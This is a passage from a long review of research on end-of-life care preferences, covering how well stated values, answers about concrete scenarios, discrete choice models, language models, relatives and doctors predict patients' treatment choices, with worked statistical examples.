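The 80% bar is easier to clear when most people give the same answer. In the Emanuels' 1991 survey, *Advance directives for medical care*, outpatients refused 85% of the treatments offered in a persistent vegetative state and 87% in dementia with a terminal illness, so always guessing "refuse" would have cleared the bar in both scenarios. Refusal was still common in *Life‐Prolonging Treatment Preferences and Their Association With Health Care Utilization* (Skolarus, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which studied 5,373 older Americans and found that 69% would reject all life-prolonging treatment if they were severely disabled or in severe pain.

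If the physicians' answers were at all similar to those in the Emanuels' scenarios, "comfort" succeeded partly because refusing treatment was common. "Treat everything" predicted acceptance, which was harder because acceptance was the less common answer in all four of those scenarios.

### Ratings of separate values

Heyland and colleagues studied people who were close to facing real decisions about medical treatment. They interviewed 278 patients, whose average age was 80, and 225 relatives in 12 Canadian hospitals. The relatives gave their own views about the patient's care rather than guessing the patient's. Everyone rated the importance of each value on a list from 1 to 10, then chose a level of treatment, from comfort care alone to every available measure, including CPR.

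Two of the researchers had predicted 18 correlations between the values. For example, they expected people who cared more about living as long as possible to care less about comfort. Only 7 of the 18 correlations appeared among patients, and 5 among relatives. Patients who gave a higher rating to living as long as possible also tended to rate comfort slightly higher (a correlation of 0.14). Even living as long as possible and the belief that life should be preserved, which sound almost like the same value, had a correlation of only 0.35.

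Most of the values also did not distinguish between people who wanted different treatments. People who wanted CPR and people who didn't both rated comfort 10 out of 10 on average, and their ratings for avoiding machines and for not having their deaths prolonged did not differ. The two groups differed only in how they rated living as long as possible and the preservation of life.

Heyland and colleagues measured the link between each value and the level of treatment with Kendall's tau, which compares people two at a time. For a value that favours longer life, let C be the probability that whoever rates the value higher also wants more aggressive treatment. Ignoring ties,

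tau = C − (1 − C) = 2C − 1

Tau is 1 if the person with the higher rating always wants more treatment, and 0 if the ratings don't help predict who does. In this study it was consistently below 0.3. At 0.3, someone who used the ratings to guess which of two patients wanted more treatment would be right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

The links were weaker still among healthier people. *Recognizing difficult trade-offs* used a similar questionnaire with 810 patients aged 50 or over at 20 Canadian family practices. Of 24 predicted correlations between values, 14 were statistically significant in the expected direction, but 11 of those were below 0.3. Correlations between values and treatment preferences ranged from 0.03 to 0.13. Even at 0.13, using patients' values to guess which of two wanted more treatment would be right less than 57% of the time.

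The patients chose among five levels of treatment. Their ratings differed much more between people who wanted every treatment and people who wanted only comfort care than across the three levels in between. When the researchers merged those three levels into one, the correlations rose to between 0.11 and 0.29. Fischer's physicians had shown a similar pattern, although they chose goals rather than rating values.

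*The Values History*, a form by Doukas and McCullough, has people mark their values before deciding about treatments. *A multigenerational study on the correlation of values and advance directives* (1992), a pilot study, gave questions from the form to grandparents, parents and children in the same families. Significant correlations between values and treatment decisions appeared mainly in the youngest generation. That is a concern for a form meant to guide care near the end of life, since doctors are far more likely to need the grandparents' answers. But the difference between generations may not hold up in a larger study.

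### Why "comfort" predicts better than "quality of life"

Life-sustaining treatment often involves accepting burdens such as pain or the risk of severe disability for a chance of living longer. People who want everything done have indicated that they would accept almost any burden for almost any chance, while people who want only comfort would almost always refuse. In both cases, the surrogate can usually decide without knowing exactly how severe the burdens are or how likely the treatment is to prolong life.

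Someone who chooses "quality of life" or "attempt cure" as a goal would accept some trade-offs and refuse others, but the goal doesn't specify which. The traveller's instruction to an AI agent, "I care about price but not at any cost," has the same gap. If the instruction had been "Always book the cheapest flight," the agent would have known to book the 5 a.m. departure, even if the traveller later regretted the early start.

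The same stated value can lead to opposite choices, as in this example with invented numbers. Ruth and Joan have both said that quality of life matters more to them than length of life. Each now has severe pneumonia and will die without a ventilator. On a ventilator, each has a 40% chance of recovering and going home, a 40% chance of surviving but needing permanent nursing-home care, and a 20% chance of dying.

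Let death count as 0 and life at home as 1. Ruth would dislike living in a nursing home but would much rather do that than die, so she puts it at 0.3. Joan considers it far worse than death and puts it at −1.5. The expected value of the ventilator is then:

Ruth: (0.4 × 1) + (0.4 × 0.3) + (0.2 × 0) = 0.52

Joan: (0.4 × 1) + (0.4 × −1.5) + (0.2 × 0) = −0.2

Refusing the ventilator means death, which counts as 0, so Ruth should accept the ventilator and Joan should refuse it. Each choice fits what the woman said. A son who knew only that his mother put quality of life first could not tell whether she was more like Ruth or Joan.

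He would also need to know the odds. If the chance of going home were 70% and the chance of a nursing home 20%, the ventilator would be worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 to Joan, and she should accept it too. Heyland describes a real patient whose living will refused "heroics" but who had a good chance of recovering from heart failure after a few hours on a ventilator. His family agreed that he probably hadn't had such good odds in mind when he wrote the will.

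People who value quality of life over length of life may still want life-sustaining treatment. *Predicting the Health-Related Values and Preferences of Geriatric Patients* (Mold, Looney and colleagues, 1994) reviewed the records of 178 older patients at an Oklahoma clinic who had completed a version of the Values History. Eighty-two per cent put quality of life ahead of length of life, yet 78% wanted CPR and 76% would accept a respirator. Since 82% and 78% add up to 160%, at least 60% of the patients must have both put quality first and wanted CPR.

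These patients weren't contradicting themselves, because the form asked what they would want in their current health, for example if their heart stopped in the doctor's office. Most of them could still look after themselves and presumably wanted to return to the life they had. They disagreed about which conditions would make life not worth living: 85% considered a permanent vegetative state worse than death, 40% said this of being unable to recognise their family, and 15% said it of living in a nursing home. Most of those who put quality first would therefore not share Joan's view, but a surrogate would want to know about the ones who did.

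### When everything is important

Rating scales don't show how much of one value a person would give up for another, because people can rate every value highly. In the family-practice survey, the median rating was 10 out of 10 for being comfortable, for having more time with family and for not having one's death prolonged, so these ratings did little to distinguish one patient from another.

Heyland told Reuters Health that patients "don't understand how their goals may compete with each other." That may be true of many of them, but high ratings are weak evidence for it. A person can sincerely want both comfort and a long life, and many people have both for years. The values compete only when an illness forces a choice, and the questionnaire had no question about what the person would give up then. *Recognizing difficult trade-offs* recommends methods that require people to make trade-offs,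 such as ranking and point allocation.

### What people think a treatment will do

Someone who has decided how much they would give up for a longer life still needs to know whether a treatment is likely to provide it. Two people with identical values may want different treatments because one person is mistaken about the chance of success.

In a national survey reported in *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* (Meier, Vilpert and colleagues, 2023), 1,469 Swiss adults aged 58 or over estimated how likely a 70-year-old who received CPR outside a hospital was to survive until hospital discharge. The true figure is below 8%, but only 9.3% of respondents chose the correct range, 0 to 25%, from the four offered. When asked about their own wishes, 65.2% wanted CPR if their heart or breathing stopped.

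People who picked the right range for the chance of survival were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse CPR, after the researchers adjusted for characteristics such as age, education and health. The difference was clearest in comparison with people who thought survival more likely than not. People who guessed between 26% and 50% did not differ significantly from those who picked the right range.

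The survey can't show that believing CPR works caused people to want it. People who badly want to be resuscitated may prefer to think that it works, and seeing CPR fail may both teach people the odds and make them less inclined to want it. The question about their wishes also didn't mention alternatives such as comfort care, so some respondents may have thought that refusing CPR meant being abandoned.

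An older American study gets closer to showing cause and effect because it told people the odds of survival and then asked them again. *The influence of the probability of survival on patients' preferences* (1994) reports interviews with 287 patients, average age 77, at a geriatrics practice in Denver. When they imagined their heart stopping during an acute illness, 41% wanted CPR. After learning that 10% to 17% of patients survive to leave hospital, only 22% did. For a chronic illness with less than a year to live, the share fell from 11% to 5%.

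The patients' values are unlikely to have changed much during an interview, so most of the shift probably came from the new information. However, there was no comparison group, and some patients may have taken the figures as a hint about what the interviewer thought sensible. If the researchers had asked only before giving the figures, a patient who cared about getting home and wanted CPR would have looked consistent. After learning the figures, the same patient could refuse CPR because they cared about getting home.

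*Understanding the treatment preferences of seriously ill patients* (2002) examines how treatment choices depend on the likely outcome. Its 226 participants, all aged 60 or over, had cancer, heart failure or lung disease and a limited life expectancy. They first said whether they would want a treatment if its outcome were certain, then answered again for different chances of a bad outcome. In each case they knew they would die of their illness without the treatment. Most advance directives record only whether a person wants a treatment, so people have to judge the outcome and the odds from what they remember or have seen on television.

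### Could the tests be at fault?

These instruments may have been too crude to detect a connection, which is a serious problem for the studies that used ratings. Their authors acknowledge that many scores clustered at the top, and Heyland and colleagues add that researchers had done little to validate the values scale. *Recognizing difficult trade-offs* suggests that patients may not have understood the differences between the three middle levels of treatment, which would weaken any correlation with their values.

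The count of failed predictions also depends on what the researchers thought people ought to say. If it is reasonable to want both comfort and a long life, the lack of a negative correlation between them isn't an inconsistency. People also differ in how freely they give high ratings, which pushes all the correlations upwards and can hide a real tension between two values. So "7 out of 18" is better evidence of flaws in the questionnaire than of confusion among patients.

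Poor rating scales can't explain the other results. Fischer's physicians chose a goal rather than rating anything, and the middle goals still often failed to predict specific choices. Forcing a choice between comfort and longer life doesn't completely solve the problem either. The dialysis patients in *Value Placed on Comfort vs Life Prolongation Among Patients* had to choose between a longer life with more pain and a shorter one with less. Comfort was the most common answer, but most of them still wanted life-prolonging treatment for the time being. These answers don't conflict, because the forced choice was about becoming very sick in the future, but someone who knew only the answer about comfort might have withheld a treatment too soon.

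Hechter, Ranger-Moore and colleagues (1999), in *Do values matter?*, took a different approach with a sample of healthy older people. They described life-threatening situations that varied in the treatment's chance of success and cost, and in the pain, physical limitation and burden to family involved. People indicated how much they wanted treatment in each situation, and the researchers estimated from the answers how strongly four values influenced them. This gets at the terms that people would accept, which a rating or a one-line goal leaves out. But the information comes from answers about concrete cases. (Whether such answers predict a person's choices in new cases is the subject of the next section.)

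Another objection is that Fischer's subjects were physicians imagining illnesses, not patients, and they may have refused treatment more or less often than the public would. Predictive value depends on the base rate, so their 80% results may not apply to other groups. However, physicians know what a ventilator or dialysis involves, which should make it easier for them to choose interventions that fit their goals. If "quality of life" was often a poor guide to what physicians wanted, it is probably no better for people who know less about the treatments. The results for family-practice patients were similarly weak in the middle of the range.

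The hardest objection to assess is that people have consistent values and lack only the information to apply them. The Denver interviews and some findings from the Canadian hospitals support this objection. More than half of the Canadian patients and relatives who said they had made a decision about life support still felt conflicted about it, mainly because they didn't know enough about the illness or the options. Although 83% of the patients had an order about life-sustaining treatment in their records, only 40% said they had made such a decision during their stay.

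Forms can also misstate wishes that a person can explain aloud. *To what extent are the wishes of a signatory reflected*, a German interview study from 2014, compared people's directives with what they told the researchers they wanted. More than half the directives contained passages that didn't match what the person said, and the most troublesome concerned time limits and the treatments that people rejected. Most participants said they had read the document carefully before the interview.

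The alternative explanation is that some people have no settled answer until they face the choice. *Recognizing difficult trade-offs* discusses this possibility and cites work in decision theory according to which values become informed and stable only once people have had to give up one thing for another. The studies here can't separate the two explanations for any individual, because a patient who lacks information and a patient who has no settled answer may fill in a form the same way.

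Better information would probably make values better predictors of choices, but the physicians' results suggest it would not be enough. The physicians were well informed, and their middle goals still left many interventions open. To decide about the ventilator, the son of the woman with pneumonia would need to know which outcomes his mother would find unacceptable and how much risk of them she would accept to get home. He would also need to know what she thought a ventilator was likely to do when she said she didn't want one.

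## Do answers about concrete cases predict new choices better?

A doctor can ask what a person would choose in a few specific situations, rather than what matters to them in general, and use the answers to predict their choice in another situation. Linda Emanuel and colleagues tested this in 1994 with the Medical Directive, a grid of treatments and illness scenarios that she had helped design. Each of 495 outpatients accepted or refused 11 treatments in each of four scenarios, and the researchers examined how well one of a person's 44 answers predicted another.

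### How much one answer reveals about another

Suppose a patient would refuse antibiotics if she were in a coma, and her doctor needs to know whether she would also refuse major surgery. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly her answer about antibiotics points to a refusal of surgery:

likelihood ratio = (share refusing antibiotics among people who refuse surgery) / (share refusing antibiotics among people who accept surgery)

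In a made-up example, if 72% of people who refuse surgery also refuse antibiotics, but only 2% of people who accept surgery do, the ratio is 0.72 / 0.02 = 36. If the two shares were equal, the ratio would be 1 and the answer about antibiotics would not help predict the choice about surgery.

The doctor combines the ratio with how likely she thought a refusal was beforehand. The calculation uses odds, which are p / (1 − p) for a probability p:

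new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

new probability = new odds / (1 + new odds)

A probability of 50% corresponds to odds of 1. Multiplying these by a ratio of 36 gives odds of 36, or a probability of 36/37 (97%).

Within a single scenario, Emanuel and colleagues found ratios at least that large. Refusing antibiotics predicted refusing major surgery with ratios of 36 to 108. Predictions across scenarios were much weaker. Refusing a treatment in the scenario with the best prognosis predicted refusing it in the others with ratios of 2.5 to 6.1.

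A doctor would rarely start from 50%, though. The outpatients in *Advance directives for medical care* refused 85% of treatments in a persistent vegetative state, 79% in dementia and 57% in a coma with a chance of recovery. The table shows how each ratio changes a starting probability of 50% and of 85%.

| Likelihood ratio | Starting from 50% | Starting from 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 71% | 93% |
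| 6.1 | 86% | 97% |
| 36 | 97% | 99.5% |

If a patient would refuse treatment even with a chance of recovery, it is safer to predict that they would also refuse it in a vegetative state, but most of the confidence in that prediction comes from the share of all patients who would refuse treatment in that state.

These ratios also apply only to refusals. In the invented figures above, 28% of the people who refuse surgery accept antibiotics, as do 98% of the people who accept surgery. Accepting antibiotics therefore has a ratio of 0.28 / 0.98, or about 0.29, which lowers the probability of refusing surgery from 50% to 22%. A doctor who took a yes to antibiotics as a yes to surgery would be wrong 22% of the time.

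### Which questions to ask first

Antibiotics are easy to tolerate, so someone who would refuse them in a particular state of health probably doesn't want to be kept alive in that state. Surgery would keep her alive in the same state, with much more pain. This is why refusing a mild treatment predicts refusing harsher ones so well.

Alpert, Hoijtink and colleagues (1996), in *Psychometric analysis of an advance directive*, found this pattern across the whole form. They analysed answers from 495 outpatients, 513 physicians and 102 members of the public. In each group the treatments formed a scale, meaning that people who accept a treatment few others want will usually accept the more popular ones too. A treatment's place on the scale depended partly on how invasive it was. People's overall willingness to be treated depended on the prognosis and the disabilities in the scenario.

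A scale like this can greatly reduce the number of questions needed. Eleven yes-or-no answers can form 2,048 patterns, but if a person's answers followed the scale perfectly, only 12 would be possible, one for each point at which she might stop accepting treatment. An interviewer could then start with a treatment in the middle, move up or down according to the answer, and find that point in at most four questions.

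Real answers are less orderly, although Alpert and colleagues report reliabilities of 0.93 to 0.98 out of a maximum of 1. Some of that consistency may come from the form, since a person who has refused the first few treatments in a column can easily keep ticking "no" without much thought.

An interviewer with little time should therefore ask about more states of health and fewer treatments in each. A good first question is whether the person would want antibiotics in the state with the best prognosis. If she refuses them, she would probably refuse most other treatments in that state, and her refusal is some evidence of what she would choose in worse states. If she accepts them, the interviewer can ask about a harsher treatment and then move to a worse state.

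The 1994 results suggest that the woman with pneumonia, who named a treatment but no state of health, left out the more useful detail. If she had said that she would refuse even antibiotics once she could no longer recognise her children, her son could have inferred a good deal about ventilators in advanced dementia. He still couldn't have inferred much about a treatable pneumonia, because answers about one state of health are a poor guide to choices in another. Interviewers should therefore ask about states the person is likely to face.

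### Estimating trade-offs from choices

The grid is also limited because each scenario combines several features in a fixed bundle. If a patient accepts a ventilator in one scenario and refuses it in another, we can't tell from her answers whether the pain, the disability or the chance of recovery made the difference. The discrete choice experiments described earlier vary such features separately, so a statistical model can estimate how much each one matters to her and predict her choice between two options she has never seen.

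The usual model is the logit, which *Methodology to derive preference for health screening programmes using discrete choice experiments* traces to the economist Daniel McFadden. For two options A and B it is:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (x_A − x_B)))

x_A and x_B list the attributes of options A and B, and β lists the person's weights. The dot means that we multiply each difference in attributes by its weight and add the results. If the sum is 0, the options are equally attractive and the probability is 50%.

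Suppose a patient's weights are 0.2 for each extra month of life and −0.5 for each week in hospital. Treatment A offers 12 months of life with 4 weeks in hospital, and treatment B offers 6 months with 1 week in hospital. The sum is:

(0.2 × 6) + (−0.5 × 3) = 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3

The probability that she picks A is 1 / (1 + exp(0.3)), or about 43%. If A offered 18 months, the sum would be 2.4 − 1.5 = 0.9 and the probability would rise to 71%. By these weights, she would accept another week in hospital for 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 more months of life. This is much more useful to a surrogate than knowing only that she cares about both living longer and spending less time in hospital.

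In practice nobody knows the weights beforehand, so a computer searches for the ones that make the person's actual picks most probable. A handful of picks will fit many different sets of weights. Ozdemir, Veldwijk and colleagues, in *Unlocking Patient Preferences*, see promise in using these methods with individual patients, partly because inconsistent picks can alert a doctor that someone needs more information or time. But they warn that the tasks can be long and demanding, and that researchers designed many of the methods to measure the average preferences of groups.

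People also may not do what they choose on paper. *How well do discrete choice experiments predict health choices?* (Quaife, Terris-Prestholt and colleagues, 2018) pooled six studies that compared predictions from imagined choices with real decisions. The predictions were right for 88% of the people who accepted what was offered, but for only 34% of those who turned it down, so the imagined choices overstated how willing people were to accept. We can't tell from this how far off predictions about ventilators would be, but a delegate who relied on them might miss many refusals.

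### Can a language model learn from sample choices?

A language model can predict a person's next choice from their earlier ones without explicit weights. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested this in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* (2026), using GPT-4 and 50 patients who each answered 48 questions. Each question offered two treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost. GPT-4 saw 28 of a patient's answers and predicted the other 20. It was right 70.5% of the time when the 28 questions were the same for every patient and 69.9% when they were chosen at random, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

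In a further experiment, 5 sample answers were almost no use, giving an accuracy of 53%. Accuracy rose to 64% with 10 answers and then levelled off.

The patients were synthetic, with answers that Cheng and colleagues generated from the real choices of people with a history of cancer. Such data can't include an actual patient's odd reasons and second thoughts. OpenAI has also long since replaced GPT-4 with stronger models. The paper describes GPT-4's accuracy as comparable to that of surrogates, but the similar percentages aren't evidence of similar skill. The relatives in the studies that Shalowitz and colleagues pooled, who averaged 68%, were answering different questions with different base rates.

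Accuracy also depends on how closely matched the options are. In the worked example, the patient picks B 57% of the time, so even predictions based on her exact weights would be right only 57% of the time on that pair. GPT-4 did better on questions where the treatments differed more obviously.

The same group's *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, presented in May 2026, studied kidney transplants and patients with more varied preferences. It simulated 605 patients using a logit model fitted to real answers. Each simulated patient made six choices between two kidneys that differed in how long they would work well, how long they would work poorly and how long the patient would have to wait. GPT-4 correctly predicted a choice it had not been shown 75.5% of the time when given one earlier choice, 78.2% when given three and 80.0% when given five.

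The first figure is suspiciously high for a prediction based on one answer. Most people presumably want a kidney that works well for longer, and a model can predict that without knowing anything about the patient. Only the modest rise from 75.5% to 80.0% clearly comes from learning about the patient.

Tests with real people support this reading. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) compared two ways of using the same language model on seven sets of choices about travel, cars, beer and credit cards, with 100 test users in each. In one, the model read a profile of the person and their past choices and predicted the next choice directly. In the other, it estimated the person's trade-offs, such as what they would pay to save an hour of travel. The researchers converted these estimates into starting weights for a logit model, then updated the weights as the person's choices came in.

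Direct prediction was never significantly better than the explicit logit model and was up to 18 percentage points less accurate. The largest gap was for real trips by Londoners, who could walk, cycle, drive or take public transport. Without any of a person's choices as input, the logit model was right 62% of the time and direct prediction 44%. A logit model fitted to other Londoners' trips was right 78% of the time, so data on similar people predicted choices better than the language model's estimates did.

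On most of the datasets, the starting weights worked almost as well when the language model had no information about the user. The model mainly contributed knowledge of how people in general choose. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) report an example of such knowledge in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*. They asked Americans and GPT-5.4 which of two life stories they would prefer for themselves, and GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

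Longer histories of choices have often helped less than one might expect. *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (2024) found little difference in the quality of GPT's recommendations between 5 past choices and 125. In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (2024), GPT-4o scored 63.5% when given 200 of a person's own statements as examples, up from 54.8% with none. Newer work suggests that the problem is how models use the answers. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), which studied people who had answered 500 questions each, argues that the bottleneck is knowing which earlier answers matter for a new question. In *BayesBench* (2026), models could infer a user's type from a series of ratings, but didn't reliably use this to predict the next rating accurately.

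People don't always repeat their own answers, so we shouldn't expect any predictor to reach 100% accuracy. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites a study of 2,058 Americans in which models built from each person's answers predicted new ones with about 72% accuracy. That was 88% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers when asked again, which implies a repeat rate of about 82%.

### The case for principles

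Concrete answers predict well when the new case resembles the old ones. We can use the weights estimated above to predict how the patient would choose between treatments that differ in months of life and weeks in hospital. The weights are no use if a new treatment might leave her in a nursing home, because none of the questions she answered involved one. If she has also said that she dreads losing her own house, a surrogate at least knows that the nursing home matters to her.

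A stated principle can also show which feature of a person's past choices was the reason for them. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, give the example of a patient who always picks doctors who take time to explain treatments, all of whom happen to be family doctors. An assistant could conclude that she wants good explanations or that she wants family doctors, and the difference matters when she needs a specialist.

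The benchmark shows language models examples in which a user always prefers options that combine a value, such as avoiding harm, with a superficial feature, such as formal language. The test questions then separate the two to see which one the models follow. Nine models from 2024 and 2025 followed the value only 30% of the time, whether they had seen 5, 20 or 40 examples. Telling them to follow the underlying value raised the figure only to 33%.

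The examples fitted both explanations equally well, so the models weren't strictly wrong. A patient might really prefer family doctors. Ashkinaze and colleagues also made the overlap perfect, which it rarely is in life, and newer models may do better. But one sentence from the user could have resolved the ambiguity, which more examples of the same kind could not. People who were told which value a user put first picked the matching option 91% of the time. *Show or Tell?* (2020) compared teaching by demonstration with teaching by explanation, and similarly found that language gives a teacher more control over how widely a lesson applies, though demonstration was more robust when teacher and learner perceived the situation differently.

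People can also correct a written principle much more easily than a list of 28 choices or a set of numerical weights. And a considered statement may deserve respect for reasons other than accuracy. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* discusses an argument by the philosophers Buchanan and Brock that an advance directive is an act of choice as well as evidence of what someone would choose. On that view, a preference that a computer infers from other answers carries less moral weight, even if the inference is right.

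Examples are somewhat better, though, at predicting similar cases. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn some of each person's ratings, on matters such as political opinions, moral judgements and offensive language, into a short profile of the values behind them. They then trained a second model to predict the person's other ratings from the profile, the original ratings or demographic details. The original ratings generally predicted best. The profiles kept more than 70% of the ratings' useful information, and demographic details usually added little.

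This comparison somewhat favors examples over principles. A profile written from a person's ratings is limited to the information in those ratings, while a person describing their own values can add to it. The held-out ratings were also of the same kind as the examples, and examples should predict best when the new cases are similar. So the result is good evidence for using concrete answers on familiar kinds of decisions, but weak evidence about unfamiliar ones.

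### Combining cases and principles

A delegate can use both stated trade-offs and observed choices. Arcanjo and colleagues' method starts with a set of trade-offs and revises them as it observes choices. A language model guessed the initial trade-offs, but the user could state them instead. The traveller might say that he would pay 30 euros to save an hour, which makes each extra minute as bad as adding 50 cents to the fare. If he then repeatedly takes slower trains that save him only 10 euros for each extra hour, the agent should lower its estimate of how much he values his time. The agent should revise a stated trade-off quickly when the person's behaviour contradicts it. On three of the seven datasets, the accuracy gained by starting from the language model's guesses rather than from no information disappeared after a single observed choice.

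Information can also go the other way, from choices to words. *From Weights to Words* (2026) puts the weights a model has inferred into ordinary language so that the person can edit them. Sorensen and colleagues suggest doing the same with their profiles, and compare the process to reflective equilibrium, philosopher John Rawls's term for adjusting general principles and particular judgements until they fit together.

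Principles seem to work better when the delegate applies only the relevant ones. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) used questionnaires to score how much people cared about each of 19 values. For each request for advice, the system multiplied a person's score for each value by its relevance to the request, then gave the language model the top two values. This advice reflected the person's priorities better than advice based on all 19. But the study did not try to predict people's choices, so it doesn't show that selecting values this way makes a delegate more accurate.

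Most of these combined methods come from research on shopping, travel and opinions. Later sections cover a prototype that learns patients' preferences from dilemmas, and an experiment that compares AI agents taught by past choices with agents taught by written prompts. A doctor can combine the two approaches without a computer by testing a patient's stated principle against a concrete case while the patient can still answer, as Heyland did with the woman who said she never wanted to be on machines.

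## How well do relatives and doctors predict, and does reading the person's values help?

The person who has to turn a patient's values into a decision is usually a spouse or adult child. Relatives have years of evidence that no questionnaire collects. The son of the woman with pneumonia, for example, has seen how she copes with pain and how she feels about being looked after. Researchers have tested how well relatives predict a patient's choices without a document describing the patient's values, and whether reading one helps.

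### How often relatives are right

Shalowitz and colleagues reported in 2006 that relatives' predictions were 68% accurate on average, so relatives were wrong about one time in three. Surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin, and having already talked about the patient's wishes didn't improve accuracy either. Shalowitz and colleagues concluded that the ability to predict can't justify relying on relatives, though there may be other reasons to rely on them.

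A later critical review of 25 studies also found poor agreement, but the quality of the methods varied and the results might not apply widely. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 34 articles and found a median accuracy of 71%, with about half the results between 64% and 75%. The studies asked very different questions, and some are older than the 2006 review, so the three-point increase over that review isn't evidence that relatives have improved.

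Accuracy depends heavily on the scenario. In *Surrogate Decision Making*, Frey, Hertwig and Herzog (2014) recruited 64 Swiss families and randomly picked one member of each to play the patient. The patient imagined eight states of health and said, for three complications in each, whether they would want treatment, such as antibiotics for pneumonia while in a persistent vegetative state. Their relatives predicted the answers in another room.

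Relatives were about 85% accurate in scenarios where more than two-thirds of patients wanted treatment, 70% where more than two-thirds refused it, and 60% where patients were divided. The 70% is less impressive than it looks, because always guessing "refuse" in those scenarios would have been right more than two-thirds of the time.

Accuracy varied with the scenario in other studies too. Meeker and Jezewski's 2005 review, *Family decision making at end of life*, found higher accuracy in more extreme scenarios. In a study of 2,750 Wisconsin couples by Carr and colleagues (2007), spouses were wrong about their partner's preferences 13% of the time in a scenario involving cognitive impairment and 26% of the time in one involving severe pain.

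The son's case is one of the harder ones because his mother's sentence suggests she would refuse the ventilator, while most people in her position would presumably accept it for a few days.

### How the question changes the score

Abdul-Razzak, Heyland and colleagues (2019), in *Patient-family agreement on values and preferences for life-sustaining treatment*, asked 313 seriously ill or very old patients in Canadian hospitals what treatment they wanted. They also asked a relative of each patient to give the relative's own opinion about the patient's care, so the study measured agreement rather than how well relatives predict patients' wishes.

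When the researchers compared only whether each person wanted CPR, 91% of the pairs agreed (kappa 0.60). When they compared all five possible answers, which combined resuscitation, medical treatment and comfort care in different ways, 56% agreed (kappa 0.39).

Much of the drop from 91% to 56% is arithmetic, since people are less likely to agree by chance when they have more answers to choose from. Rearranging the formula for kappa shows how much less likely:

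chance agreement = (observed agreement − kappa) / (1 − kappa)

For the CPR question this is (0.91 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or about 78%. For the five options it is (0.56 − 0.39) / (1 − 0.39), or about 28%. Kappa, which corrects for chance, fell too, so the pairs also disagreed about matters that the CPR question doesn't cover. Two people can both say no to CPR while one wants every other treatment and the other wants only comfort care. The 91% agreement is therefore somewhat reassuring for a doctor writing a resuscitation order, but less helpful to a son deciding about a ventilator.

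Agreement on values was lower still, at 42% across eight questions. It was 72% on the importance of keeping the patient comfortable, which nearly everyone rates highly, and only 20% on how important respecting the family's wishes was to the patient.

Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, show that measured accuracy also depends heavily on how strictly answers are scored. They asked 667 Swiss adults aged 50 or over to rate how much 11 things mattered to their partner near the end of life, such as being free of pain or choosing where to die, on a four-point scale from "very important" to "not important". On average, respondents matched their partner's exact answer on 5.1 of the 11. When the top two ratings counted as one answer and the bottom two as another, the average rose to 8.6. The looser score overstates how well respondents knew their partners, because more than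 90% of people rated some of these things as important, so anyone could have guessed those answers.

The same people averaged 1.9 correct answers on three questions about medical treatment, yet more than 80% thought they knew their partner's wishes "rather" or "very" well. Those who felt surer were more accurate, but far too many felt sure for confidence to be a good way to spot mistakes.

### What doctors achieve

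Patients tend to trust their doctors about as much as their families to represent their wishes. In *Substituted judgment* (1991), Seckler and colleagues asked older patients with chronic illnesses whether they would want CPR in their current health and if they developed progressive dementia. They also asked the patients' own doctors and close relatives to predict the answers. Most patients expected their doctor (90%) and their family (87%) to represent their wishes accurately.

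Agreement ranged from 59% to 88%, and kappa was never above 0.3. Most patients wanted CPR in both scenarios, so some of that agreement came from the base rate. Few of the doctors and relatives had had much chance to learn what the patient wanted, since only 16% of the patients had ever discussed resuscitation with the relative and 7% with the doctor.

Relatives seem to predict patients' wishes better than doctors do. Coppola and colleagues (2001), in *Accuracy of primary care and hospital-based physicians' predictions*, compared the two groups on the same scenarios and found that relatives were more accurate. Emergency and critical care doctors are the most likely to be on duty when someone has to decide about a ventilator. Those in the study had never met the patients, and they were the least accurate when they had no directive to read.

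### Why relatives guess wrong

One common cause of wrong predictions is projection, in which the surrogate assumes the patient wants what the surrogate would want. Fagerlin and colleagues (2001), in *Projection in surrogate decisions about life-sustaining medical treatments*, studied 60 students predicting for a parent and 361 older outpatients with the surrogates they had chosen. The surrogates predicted the patient's choices and stated their own. Their predictions were closer to their own wishes than to the patient's, and most of their errors came from projection.

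Projection can still be a sensible strategy. Suppose a daughter and her mother would make the same choice in 70% of cases. If the daughter always predicts her own choice, she will be right 70% of the time, which is slightly better than the average surrogate. All of her errors will be projection errors, but predicting the opposite of what she wants would make her right only 30% of the time. To do better than 70%, she would have to know where she and her mother differ. Fagerlin and colleagues found that surrogates were right more often when they projected than when they predicted something different from their own choice.

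A surrogate can also confuse what the patient would choose with what would be good for the patient. In *Patient and Surrogate Disagreement in End-of-Life Decisions*, Marks and Arkes (2008) studied surrogates who had wrongly predicted the preferences of seriously ill hospital patients. They compared each wrong prediction with what the surrogate wanted for the patient, which may differ from what the surrogate would want personally. The two matched for 90 of the 144 surrogates who were wrong about CPR (62.5%) and for 260 of the 294 who were wrong about whether the patient preferred a longer life or relief of pain (88.4%). Each question had two possible answers, so about half would match by chance if there were no connection. The CPR result is therefore only moderately striking, but the other is hard to attribute to chance.

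A surrogate who correctly predicts what a person would choose may still choose differently for them. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 British adults about a burdensome treatment without which the patient would die. Its chance of success ranged from 90% to 10%, and if it failed, the patient would be left bedbound or unaware. Participants chose for themselves, chose for their partner and predicted what their partner would choose. The researchers found the chance of success at which each person switched from accepting the treatment to refusing it. Someone who accepted it at 40% and refused it at 30% had a switching point of 35%.

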